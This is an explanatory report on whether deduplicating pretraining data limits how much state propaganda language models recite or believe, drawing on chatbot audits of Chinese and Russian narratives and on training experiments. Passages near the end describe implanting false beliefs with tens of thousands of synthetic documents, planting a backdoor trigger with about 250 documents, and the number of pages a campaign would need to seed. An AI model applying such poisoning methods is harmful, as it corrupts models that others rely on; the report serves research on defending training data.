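Deduplication reduces memorization when its definition of a copy matches the way a text spreads:

| Form of republication | What each further copy adds to memorizing the wording | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The same page, unchanged | A full copy | Exact deduplication across the whole dataset |
| The same article with light edits | About 0.6 of a copy or more | Fuzzy deduplication across the whole dataset |
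| The same passage in otherwise different pages | A full copy of the passage | Removal of repeated passages, if the passage is long enough |
| A rewrite by a language model | 0.13–0.34 of a copy in a small model | Semantic deduplication, in some cases |
| A translation | Unknown | Semantic deduplication, if its model covers both languages |

When twenty lightly edited copies of a story fall at random into 32 shards, about fifteen survive, as calculated earlier. If recitation kept growing with the cube of the number of copies, as Kandpal and colleagues found between one copy and ten, reducing twenty copies to fifteen would cut unprompted recitation by a little more than half, while reducing them to one would cut it by a factor of about 8,000. TxT360's rule would then repeat that one copy five times, raising recitation about 125-fold. These figures are rough because the cubic growth comes from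 small models and real near-copies are not identical, but they show how sharding or count-based upweighting can undo much of the benefit of deduplication.

An English-only model is unlikely to memorize the wording of the phone call story if the pipeline finds the same-language copies. A model would rarely reproduce a short article word for word after seeing one copy among trillions of tokens. The official phrases that Waight and colleagues found across the Chinese web are more likely to be memorized, because they recur in many of the documents that survive deduplication. Many of these phrases are probably too short for even the 50-token rule to remove.

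## What it means for a model to believe a narrative, and how audits test it

Chatbot audits often report a single figure for how much propaganda the chatbots "repeat". Recitation is only one of the behaviours that can produce this figure, and deduplication does not affect all of them.

### Reciting, preferring, taking a stance and fetching

| What the model does | How to test it | What the result would look like for Zelenskyy's supposed phone call |
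|---|---|---|
| Recites a text | Supply the start of a passage and compare the model's continuation with the original | The model completes the Pravda article |
| Prefers a claim to its rival | Compare the probabilities of two contradictory statements, or make the model choose | "The call took place" gets a higher probability than "the call never took place" |
| Expresses a stance | Ask many differently worded questions with web search off, and have people or another model rate the answers | The model treats the call as real in answers about De Wever, Belgian policy and Ukrainian troop numbers |
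| Repeats a fetched page | Record which pages the chatbot fetches and cites, then ask again with search off | The story appears in answers only when search is on |

A *trained-in belief* is a claim or stance that a model expresses across varied questions, drawing on its weights rather than fetched text. The term describes a pattern in the model's answers and implies nothing about whether the model understands them. A single answer is weak evidence of such a belief, since the wording of the question may have prompted it.

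Preference is harder to test on commercial models because their probabilities are often unavailable. Making a model choose between two statements can also hide that it gives both a low probability. And a model can prefer the correct facts while presenting them in a way that favors one side. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined answers about the Russia-Ukraine war for features such as framing, emotional language and the choice of place names. Each model had stable leanings that standard measures of factual accuracy did not detect.

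A chatbot can also retrieve a propaganda page without supporting its claims. In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots connected to search engines and got 416 answers. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used the link to support a false claim. Another 17 answers supported a false claim without using a Pravda link. An audit that counted citations would have flagged 30 answers that didn't use Pravda to support a false claim and missed most of the answers that supported one.

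### State phrases and favourable answers in commercial models

Waight and colleagues tested recitation and stance separately in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models could not search the web in these tests, so their answers came from their weights.

For the recitation test (study 2), the researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish Chinese state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 phrases typical of the other text. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and measured how many edits would turn its continuation into the real ending. They counted the phrase as memorized if the edits came to less than 40% of the length. The five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The state phrases were on average harder to predict, so predictability does not explain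 how often the models completed them.

The researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to memorize, so these rates don't measure what share of all state media the models can recite. They do show that some official wording got through whatever deduplication the two companies used.

In Study 4, Waight and colleagues measured stance by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translating the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know the original language of each answer, chose the one that reflected better on the leader, institution or country in question. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time when the subject was China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was not.

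A language model then judged a larger set of answers from four models. For questions about China, it rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Study 5 used 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and the Chinese answers were again more favourable.

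These percentages count how often one answer beat the other. They are a poor measure of how much the answers differed, since an answer can win by leaving out a single criticism. They also show that a model's stance can vary independently of what it can recite. GPT-3.5 has the same weights, including any memorized slogans, whichever language a user writes in, but its stance on the Chinese government changes with the language.

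In Study 6, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries. At least 70% of the speakers of each country's national language live in that country, so its media probably account for much of the text about its politics in that language. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages, and some models' national-language answers were slightly less favourable.

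### Other explanations for the language gap

Chinese text might favour China even without state media. Many people write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do, and a model trained on their writing would give warmer answers about China when asked in Chinese. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and try to separate it from the state's influence, but nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4o without the state text and compare the results.

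The questions about other subjects rule out the possibility that answers in Chinese are simply more positive about everything, but not that they reflect ordinary patriotism. Study 6 is better evidence against the patriotism explanation, because Danes and Norwegians presumably like their countries too, yet models show no comparable favouritism in the languages of countries with a free press. In a separate experiment, extra training on scripted news also moved a small open model further than extra training on other Chinese text did.

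However, countries without a free press also differ from the others in ways unrelated to their media. Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, for example, have far less text online than Sweden, and models may handle their languages worse. To check whether models generally answer differently in such languages, Waight and colleagues used them to ask about the United States and China, and the trend did not appear. To check whether unusually harsh English text caused the gap, they repeated the comparison with Spanish and with Chinese in place of English. The results held, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. Together, these results make state control a more plausible explanation than patriotism alone, but the evidence remains a correlation across 37 countries.

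Even if state control is the cause, the number of copied articles may explain only part of the effect. Governments that fill newspapers with their own text also censor their critics. Deduplication could remove the extra copies of an official article, but it couldn't supply the critical articles that nobody was allowed to publish.

Waight and colleagues stress that none of their studies is decisive alone. They captured only some of the ways states shape text, and they don't know how closely their training experiment resembles commercial practice. They also note that a developer could remove the language gap, for instance by translating questions behind the scenes, without removing the underlying influence.

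### Results for newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, by which time most of its models were out of use. The team therefore repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 on models from 2025 and 2026. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, which presents the results for a general audience, shows the pattern from study 6 again for GPT-5.5. Solomon Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries, now including China. Every newer model also gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

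Messing also found that the newer models complete state phrases at much higher rates. This is unsurprising because larger models generally memorize more, but some of the increase may come from a change of method. According to the project's page *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the old ones, and were explicitly told to continue the text without comment. For old and new models alike, the researchers looked for the best match anywhere in the answer, but a longer answer has more places where a match can occur.

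Measuring the gap between languages can also miss a strong stance. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, is so favourable to China in both languages that the difference between them is small. *Cross-Model Audit* compared models with one another in each language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both. Messing spot-checked the model's English answers and found official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy". The cause may be post-training under Chinese regulation, in which case deduplicating the web data would do little to change the stance.

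Refusals further complicate the comparison. *Cross-National Audit* excluded every question that a model refused in either language, which removed 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5. If a model refuses the most sensitive questions, its score reflects only the milder ones.

### Why audits of Russian narratives disagree

Audits of Russian propaganda in chatbots have produced figures from 5% to about 70%. The best known, 33%, comes from a test published in March 2025 by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the Pravda network, with questions such as "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", according to The Daily Declaration (2025).

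Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Those answers came from only 13 questions, each put to every chatbot eight times, so a different set of questions could easily have produced a different rate.

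In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a much larger study, which appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower for questions from ordinary news.

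GDI found the highest rates when it tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large in 2026 on data voids, which are topics with little or no mainstream coverage. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, researchers at NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, counted sources instead of claims. They analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election from four AI search assistants.

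| Audit | Main result | Was web search on? |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 33% of answers repeated a false claim | Mixed: the ten included search-based services such as Perplexity |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site | Yes |
| GDI, October 2026 | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated a contested or false claim | Yes |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian cited hostile-state sources | Yes |
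| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Under 10% agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Not specified in their summary, but they counted cited websites |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 70% of answers about data voids and in 2% of all others. An audit that asked only about data voids would correctly measure a rate of 70%, while one with a tenth of its questions on such topics would correctly measure about 9%. The analysis site Riddle Russia similarly argues that NewsGuard's findings and those of Alyukov and colleagues are compatible, because chatbots do worst on obscure topics.

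How an audit counts answers matters almost as much. GDI's 70% includes answers that attributed a claim to the Russian defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. As a share of all answers in the test, that is about 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude. These rates are still high but much closer to those in the other audits.

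A single run can also mislead. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The answers ranged from "Yes" to saying there was no evidence, with two kinds of attributed answer in between. Alyukov and colleagues found that Gemini's answers to the same question differed 17% of the time on whether they supported the false claim.

Two other audits from the summer of 2026 are consistent with this. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organization. According to InternetUA, about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, while 52% refuted them. Euronews (2026) describes one answer in which Mistral Small 3.2 backed a story about cryptocurrency mining by Zelenskyy's circle and cited the foundation's "investigation". NewsGuard and the broadcaster NPR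 later tested falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked them, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

The results from Latvia fit the data-void explanation less well. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile-state sources most often in answers on well-documented topics. Most of these sources were openly Russian state media and institutions, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. The answers were generally factual, so an assistant may have cited a Russian state agency for something that was true. Data voids may explain why chatbots repeat obscure falsehoods, while the language of the question has more to do with which sources they cite on ordinary subjects.

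### Which findings deduplication could change

The citation rates in Latvia and the number of Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues counted depend on search indexes and on how each assistant selects sources, so deduplication would not change them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues similarly attribute the differences between languages mainly to retrieval practices rather than a coordinated campaign, because citations did not increase before the election.

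Alyukov and colleagues go further and conclude that there is little evidence for "grooming", the deliberate seeding of text to influence language models. Their evidence is stronger against influence through search than through training. Pravda links appeared almost only on narrow questions, which suggests that the chatbots rarely found those pages in searches. But a claim learned in training could appear in an answer without any link. The 17 supporting answers that did not rely on a Pravda link might include such cases, or the chatbots might have used other websites, invented an answer or accepted the question's premise.

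GDI's test of an exclusion list has a similar ambiguity. Blocking 191 sites reduced the number of answers for which they appeared in Claude's search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13 of 34, too small a sample to show a difference. Claude may have found the same stories on other websites. That is a more likely explanation than memory from training for a claim as recent as the capture of Volnoye, which Russian state media reported in July 2026.

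Training could still influence what a model does with a page after fetching it. A model trained on many accounts of the war from different sides might be more likely to challenge a ministry's claim than one trained on data that repeated the ministry's version. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral, but GDI's test does not show whether pretraining data, post-training or the search system caused the difference.

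Of these findings, deduplication could most directly affect the recitation in study 2, though probably only if it also removed short phrases from otherwise different documents.

The favourable answers in studies 4 to 6 might also change, but only if repetition helped to produce them. These studies compare languages and countries, but none varies how often a text appears in the training data. A direct test would ask two models the same questions with search off. The models' training would differ only in whether the developer removed the copies.

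## Whether repeated claims change what a model believes

Nobody seems to have published such a test. Waight and colleagues describe something close to it as the ideal experiment, but say they didn't run it because companies keep their training methods secret and training many large models from scratch on different mixes of text costs too much. A small version would be feasible with the three C4 models that Lee and colleagues trained in 2021, which differ only in the deduplication of their data. Anyone with access to them could compare the probabilities they assign to contradictory political statements. Until somebody does this, the evidence on the third and fourth premises has to come from experiments that changed something else, such as the wording of the repetitions or the amount of text on the other side.

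### Ten copies against ten paraphrases

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison of copying with rewording in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, and added short passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the training data. Some models trained on the same passage ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. Others trained on ten different paraphrases of it, and others trained on the passage only once.

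After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to a key phrase in three kinds of test sentence. The first kind was copied word for word from the passage, the second paraphrased it, and the third required the model to combine facts from several sentences in the passage.

Each exposure raised these probabilities immediately, and part of the gain faded as training moved on to other text. Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even on the paraphrased test sentences, but those gains also faded faster. By step 2,000, long after the last exposure, the remaining gains from copies and paraphrases were similar.

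The forgetting followed a regular curve. If *R* is the share of the gain that the model still retains, the change in *R* between *t*₁ and *t*₂ steps after the final peak is roughly

Δ*R* ≈ −*a* × log(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

A larger *a* means faster forgetting. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues report these values:

| Text the model had already trained on | Copied sentences: copies / paraphrases | Paraphrased sentences: copies / paraphrases | Combined facts: copies / paraphrases |
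|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion tokens | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.14 |
| 500 billion tokens | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.15 |
| 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.19 |

Paraphrases have a clear advantage in the first two rows. In the last row, which is closest to a finished model, the advantage has mostly disappeared, and for combined facts it has reversed. Chang and colleagues attribute the slower forgetting of copies at that stage to the lower learning rate. So the experiment gives only moderate support to the idea that a model keeps reworded facts longer than copied ones.

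Other work makes a stronger case for variety. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), cited by Chang and colleagues, found that a model must be trained on a fact in diverse forms during pretraining to retrieve it reliably later. The *Hubble* experiments with paraphrased biographies also supported this finding.

### Implanting a belief on purpose

Variety also mattered when researchers tried to make a model believe something false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents consistent with it. The model listed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, came up with ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the texts. The researchers mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model, further on the mixture.

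The models did much more than recite the claims. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In practical tasks like writing the oven code, the models consistently used the claims they had learned, except absurd ones. They also kept most of the beliefs when a prompt told them that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles.

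Models adopted claims less consistently when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when the researchers asked the model to critique a text that stated it. Auditors who used only one of these tests would have misjudged the model's "belief".

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of a single description of the false world. They concluded that the diversity of the documents was a key reason the beliefs spread to related questions. The same article on ninety websites provides even less variety than paraphrases do.

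*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the same method, with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and reports that using fewer documents or adding more unrelated text also affected belief in the false claims. Few real stories get 40,000 different documents, and none makes up half of a model's final round of training. The method shows what a model can come to believe from documents alone, when they are far more numerous and a far larger share of its training than those from an ordinary campaign.

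The claims most like Zelenskyy's supposed phone call concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Slocum and colleagues could implant these claims, but the model already leaned towards many of them before being trained on them. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so the false versions, in which the events never happened, sounded more likely. Plausible propaganda has the same advantage of sounding likely before a model is trained on it.

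### Whether deduplication removes the least influential copies

These results may weaken the third premise. Deduplication removes copies but keeps rewordings, so if a model's beliefs depend mainly on varied wording, it removes the pages that influence them least. A campaign could then lose nearly all its pages and keep much of its influence. In the earlier example of 1,080 pages, full deduplication leaves twelve differently written articles, close to what Chang and colleagues gave a model in their paraphrase runs.

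Their results only partly support this. Ten identical copies had about the same final effect as ten paraphrases. However, the first exposure to a passage raised the probabilities more than later exposures did, so removing nine copies out of ten removes less than nine tenths of the immediate gain.

A better argument for deduplication is that it puts more text between the remaining copies. Chang and colleagues propose a *learnability threshold*, a limit on how much other text can separate two encounters with a fact before the gain from the first fades completely. Beyond that limit, the gains would never accumulate. In Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 1,080 evenly spread pages would appear about once every 5.5 billion tokens. Twelve pages would appear about once every 490 billion, which is almost as many tokens as the middle model in the table had previously been trained on.

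Nobody knows whether the threshold lies between these intervals. If it does, deduplication would keep the narrative from building up, even though the twelve remaining articles are all worded differently. Chang and colleagues expect the threshold to depend on the kind of fact and on how much related text the model is trained on, and a state narrative usually comes with plenty of it.

### When other texts disagree

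No texts contradicted the claims about the invented government of Mars. In real training data, other texts often contradict a narrative, and which version a model believes can depend on how the texts are written. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of personal details, including birthplace and employer. For example, they presented one set in five newspaper-style texts and the other in five social media posts. They then trained Llama 2 7B on both sets and checked which details it assigned a higher probability.

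The newspaper version won 60.7% of the comparisons with social media and 63.9% of those with novels. Correct spelling won 59.5% of the comparisons with poor spelling. These rates varied widely by type of fact. Against social media, the newspaper style won 77.6% of the time for birth dates but only 52.5% for employers. In one family of models tested at different sizes, the preference for newspaper style grew with model size.

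This preference gives state media an advantage over forum posts and personal blogs, but not over fact-checks or independent news reports, which have the same style.

Li and colleagues then tested whether models learn to favour a source that other texts agree with. They attributed conflicting details to made-up newspapers and varied how many other texts backed each newspaper. When the newspapers had equal backing, the model had almost no preference. When one newspaper had more backing, the model also favoured that newspaper's details about people whom no other text described.

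Mass republication could therefore help a narrative indirectly. If many pages repeat what a state news agency reports, a model might give more weight to the agency's other claims, including ones nobody has repeated. The supporting texts in the experiment came from various templates, so the result is about agreement more than copying, and deduplication doesn't remove agreement expressed in different words. The effect also requires text that names the source. Text extraction usually removes the masthead, but an article that cites the agency in its first sentence would still name it.

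#### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that true claims, which fit together, have a built-in advantage over random errors but generally none over errors that also fit together. The experiments used maths problems that each appeared with a correct solution and a wrong one. In some datasets the errors were random, and in others a single false rule produced all of them.

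Comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer would be misleading. Suppose a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and the error can take ten forms. It gives the correct answer 50% of the probability and each wrong answer only 5%, so the truth seems to win easily. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the possible wrong answers:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false))

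A model that only matches frequencies scores 50%, however many forms the error takes.

| Model size | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The larger models had a different architecture and answered problems that were not in their training data, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the others. Still, in every row the models somewhat favored the truth when the errors were scattered, but showed little or no preference for it when the same falsehood was repeated consistently.

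The reason is less clear. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that a model favours whichever set of answers it can store more compactly, but he has withdrawn that explanation because two experiments meant to confirm it failed to do so. In another dataset, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct answers over a consistent false rule by 55.6% to 44.4%, so making a falsehood consistent does not always stop a model from favouring the truth.

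A coordinated narrative resembles the consistent false rule because its sources repeat the same claim, as the twenty Pravda pages did. Reporters who independently misheard a government source would make different mistakes, so no one mistake would be repeated often. A campaign that offered several incompatible explanations of one event would be more like the random errors, and this evidence suggests it would influence a model slightly less.

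Still, a false rule of arithmetic applies to thousands of problems, whereas a false claim about a phone call concerns a single event. Krestnikov's test on Wikipedia text is closer to news. It replaced names consistently throughout the data, for example turning every "France" into "Japan", and mixed the altered paragraphs in equal parts with the originals. Small models favoured the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the truth in this test either.

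When a falsehood is consistent, whether a model favours it over the truth depends largely on how often each appears in the training data. A model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. These results are the best support for the third premise as it applies to belief. In the example of 1,080 pages, the narrative has 96% of the exposures without deduplication, 23% after full deduplication and 60% under TxT360's weights. If the maths results carried over, a model would favour the narrative without deduplication, the contradictions after full deduplication, and the narrative again under TxT360's weights.

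That conclusion is less certain because Krestnikov's percentages are based on solutions to many different problems. This makes them closer to a count of distinct articles than to a count of websites carrying one article. A thousand copies of one article may move the balance less than a thousand separately written articles would.

Evidence from full-size training data also indicates that composition matters. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified documents by political leaning and by their stance on eight policy issues, and compared the results with the stances of Pythia-12B, Falcon-11B and versions of Olmo 3 7B. The skew of the data correlated strongly with the stance of most of the models before post-training. This is a correlation across a few models, and it doesn't separate the effect of copies from that of distinct texts. Olmo 3's web data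 was evidently still not politically neutral after three deduplication passes.

### What 6,400 scripted articles did

In their study 3, Waight and colleagues tested the effect of state media itself by giving Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on Chinese newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to government scripts. The model was suitable because it had trained on very little Chinese, and so very likely on almost no Chinese state media.

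The researchers trained two other versions of the model as controls. One used unscripted articles from the same newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The other used Chinese web pages of similar length from CulturaX, after the researchers had removed any that overlapped with state-coordinated text. All versions then received the same mostly English instruction training so that they could answer questions.

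The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable than those of a model without the extra pretraining. After 6,400 scripted examples, GPT-4o judged them more favourable almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, the project's page on this experiment, shows that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable and that scripted news had the strongest effect. Some of the increase therefore comes from training on Chinese text in general.

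The differences were large as well as frequent. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 examples of ordinary web text both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered that China's system is a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

#### Whether copies caused the shift

Waight and colleagues deduplicated both newspaper collections before matching them, so identical copies probably did not cause the shift. Each collection had 41,517 articles, so training could reach 6,400 examples without repeating any. However, the paper does not describe the deduplication method, so near-copies may have remained, and articles that follow government scripts are likely to share whole paragraphs.

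This is a problem for the fourth premise. The text that influenced the model had already been deduplicated, but thousands of separate articles in it shared a message and a stock of official phrases. The experiment does not test the third premise, because it never compares one copy of an article with many.

The experiment used little scripted news in absolute terms. The 6,400 examples had at most 512 tokens each, so they total no more than 3.3 million tokens. The Chinese part of CulturaX has 3.1 million documents that overlap with state-coordinated media, nearly 500 times the number of examples. But those documents are one in sixty of the total, while the extra round of training in the experiment used only scripted news. That round also came late, just before instruction training, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that recent text tends to influence a model more. They present the result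 as a plausible mechanism and don't claim to reproduce commercial training.

The finding is fairly robust within those limits. The researchers saw the same pattern when they used Llama 3.1 8B and when they let the extra training change fewer of the model's parameters. The pattern weakened when they translated the instruction-training data into Chinese, which suggests that post-training in the language of the propaganda can undo part of the propaganda's effect.

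### A small dose spread through pretraining

Graf and colleagues come closer to real conditions in one respect, because they mixed slanted text into pretraining from the beginning and varied the amount. Their short texts favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. For each of three pairs of companies, they used 40 texts in training and kept 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the favoured company's version of a sentence.

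The table shows the increase in that figure, in percentage points, over a model of the same size trained without the slanted text. The doses are shares of all training tokens.

| Model size | Before instruction training: 0.001% / 0.01% / 0.1% | After instruction training: 0.001% / 0.01% / 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 / 9.5 / 18.6 | 1.8 / 5.5 / 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 / 16.0 / 20.1 | 3.1 / 5.3 / 5.6 |
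| 260 million | 6.5 / 15.1 / 19.6 | 4.2 / 2.9 / 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 / 17.6 / 20.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 / 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 / 18.7 / 19.0 | 2.3 / 3.3 / 2.6 |

Each run used only 40 texts, so a higher dose meant repeating the same texts more often. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens. If each text had about 50 tokens, the lowest dose repeated each one about 260 times and the highest about 26,000 times. Before instruction training, 99% fewer repeats still produced 59% of the effect (11.2 points out of 19.0).

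The number of copies therefore matters, as the third premise requires, but with strongly diminishing returns. This makes the fourth premise hard to satisfy, because a developer who removes most of the copies but leaves a few hundred gains little. Full deduplication would leave one copy of each of the 40 texts, a lower dose than any Graf and colleagues tested. In the smallest model, where the lowest dose was about 13 repeats per text, the effect was just 3 points.

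In the three largest models, instruction training reduced the effect of the highest dose more than cutting that dose by 99% did. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it left an increase of 2 to 3 points at every dose, which may be noise because there were few test questions. Texts written as plain prose, without question and answer labels, had no effect in that model after instruction training, even at the highest dose. Ordinary web pages look more like those texts than like labelled questions and answers.

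Post-training may not solve the problem. The scripted news in Waight and colleagues' experiment still affected answers after instruction training, and the commercial models in their audits had been through far more of it. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain their different results. Waight and colleagues used thousands of long articles instead of 40 short texts, trained on them last, and tested in a language that the instruction training hardly covered. Assistants also learn to be even-handed on questions like which aircraft maker is better. Nobody has yet varied these factors separately.

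### Why 250 documents is not a threshold for propaganda

Discussions of this subject often mention a much smaller number, about 250 documents. Graf and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues, who found that this many documents are enough to plant a *backdoor* in a model, regardless of the size of the model or its training data. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave in response to a particular trigger, such as answering with nonsense whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase.

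A trigger can be a phrase that appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other text conflicts with the 250 documents that contain it. This is probably why adding more ordinary text does not dilute their effect. When a belief is contested, other texts do conflict with the false claim. The outcome depended largely on the proportion of false to true solutions in Krestnikov's experiments, and on the proportion of supporting texts in Li and colleagues'. Deduplication would be a poor defence if 250 documents could change a political belief as reliably as they can implant a trigger, because a campaign can easily write 250 different articles.

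To succeed, a backdoor has to work for one exact trigger, while a trained-in belief has to appear in answers to questions the campaign's writers never anticipated and survive post-training on related subjects.

The phone call story is somewhere between the two. Few pages contradict it directly, but the model has trained on a huge amount of text about Zelenskyy and the war, and people can ask about the call in any words they like. A few hundred varied articles might be enough to make a model repeat such a story, but the backdoor result does not establish that.

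Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as a target for planted comments. They estimate that 0.13% of pages would carry a comment into the training data, so reaching that target would take attempts on about 190,000 pages.

### A campaign in eleven languages

Deduplication usually keeps every translation of a story, so it matters whether translations affect a model the way repetitions do. Kazdan and colleagues found that a text and its translation produce more similar weight updates in more capable models. This similarity grew during training, and larger models reached the same level in fewer steps.

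They describe this with a number ρ between 0 and 1, the part of a text's push on the weights that comes from its meaning and not from its wording or language. Under the simplifying assumptions of their model, the combined push of *n* versions of one text, relative to the push of a single version, is

√(*n* × (1 + ρ × (*n* − 1)))

For a story in eleven languages, this gives 3.3 if ρ is 0, 8.1 if ρ is 0.5 and 11 if ρ is 1. When ρ is 0, the versions change the model in unrelated directions and it mostly learns eleven separate texts, whereas when ρ is 1, their effects add up as fully as those of eleven identical copies. A multilingual campaign could therefore use translation to regain some of the repetition that deduplication had removed, and it would gain more as models improved.

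The formula overstates the effect in actual training because it assumes that all the updates act on the same weights. Once a model has learned from the first version, it learns less from the others. The shared direction may also have little to do with belief, because an article that denies the story has the same topic, names and events as the original and its translation. Kazdan and colleagues' training runs do not settle this, because they used exact repeats in English, in models with at most 344 million parameters.

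Tests of models' answers show only partial transfer between languages. Waight and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on scripted news in simplified Chinese, then asked it about China in other languages. Its answers shifted most in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and less in Korean and English.

A more capable model may transfer more between languages. But even the 2026 models in the team's audits gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, which would be hard to explain if they had merged everything they learned across languages. Eleven translations of the phone call story would probably reinforce one another more than eleven unrelated stories, but less than eleven copies in a single language.

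## Weighting documents by their source

Deduplication treats the eleven translations of the phone call story as eleven different texts. A filter that checks web addresses could remove them all, because the Pravda network posted them on its own sites. Such filtering is one form of *source weighting*, which gives documents more or less influence in training based on who published them, whatever their wording or language.

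Weighting documents by their source only works if the web address shows who is behind the text. RT's address does, because the Russian state openly owns RT. The addresses in a network of new domains such as Pravda do so only after somebody has exposed the network. The address doesn't show that a text came from a government when it appears on the website of a local newspaper or a machine manufacturer.

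### Blocklists

A blocklist is a list of domains whose pages the developer discards. Olmo 3's pipeline uses one against spam and adult sites. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, also used one against propaganda when it built a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe removing the Pravda network, domains under EU sanctions and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. As far as they know, no developer had filtered training data for state propaganda before.

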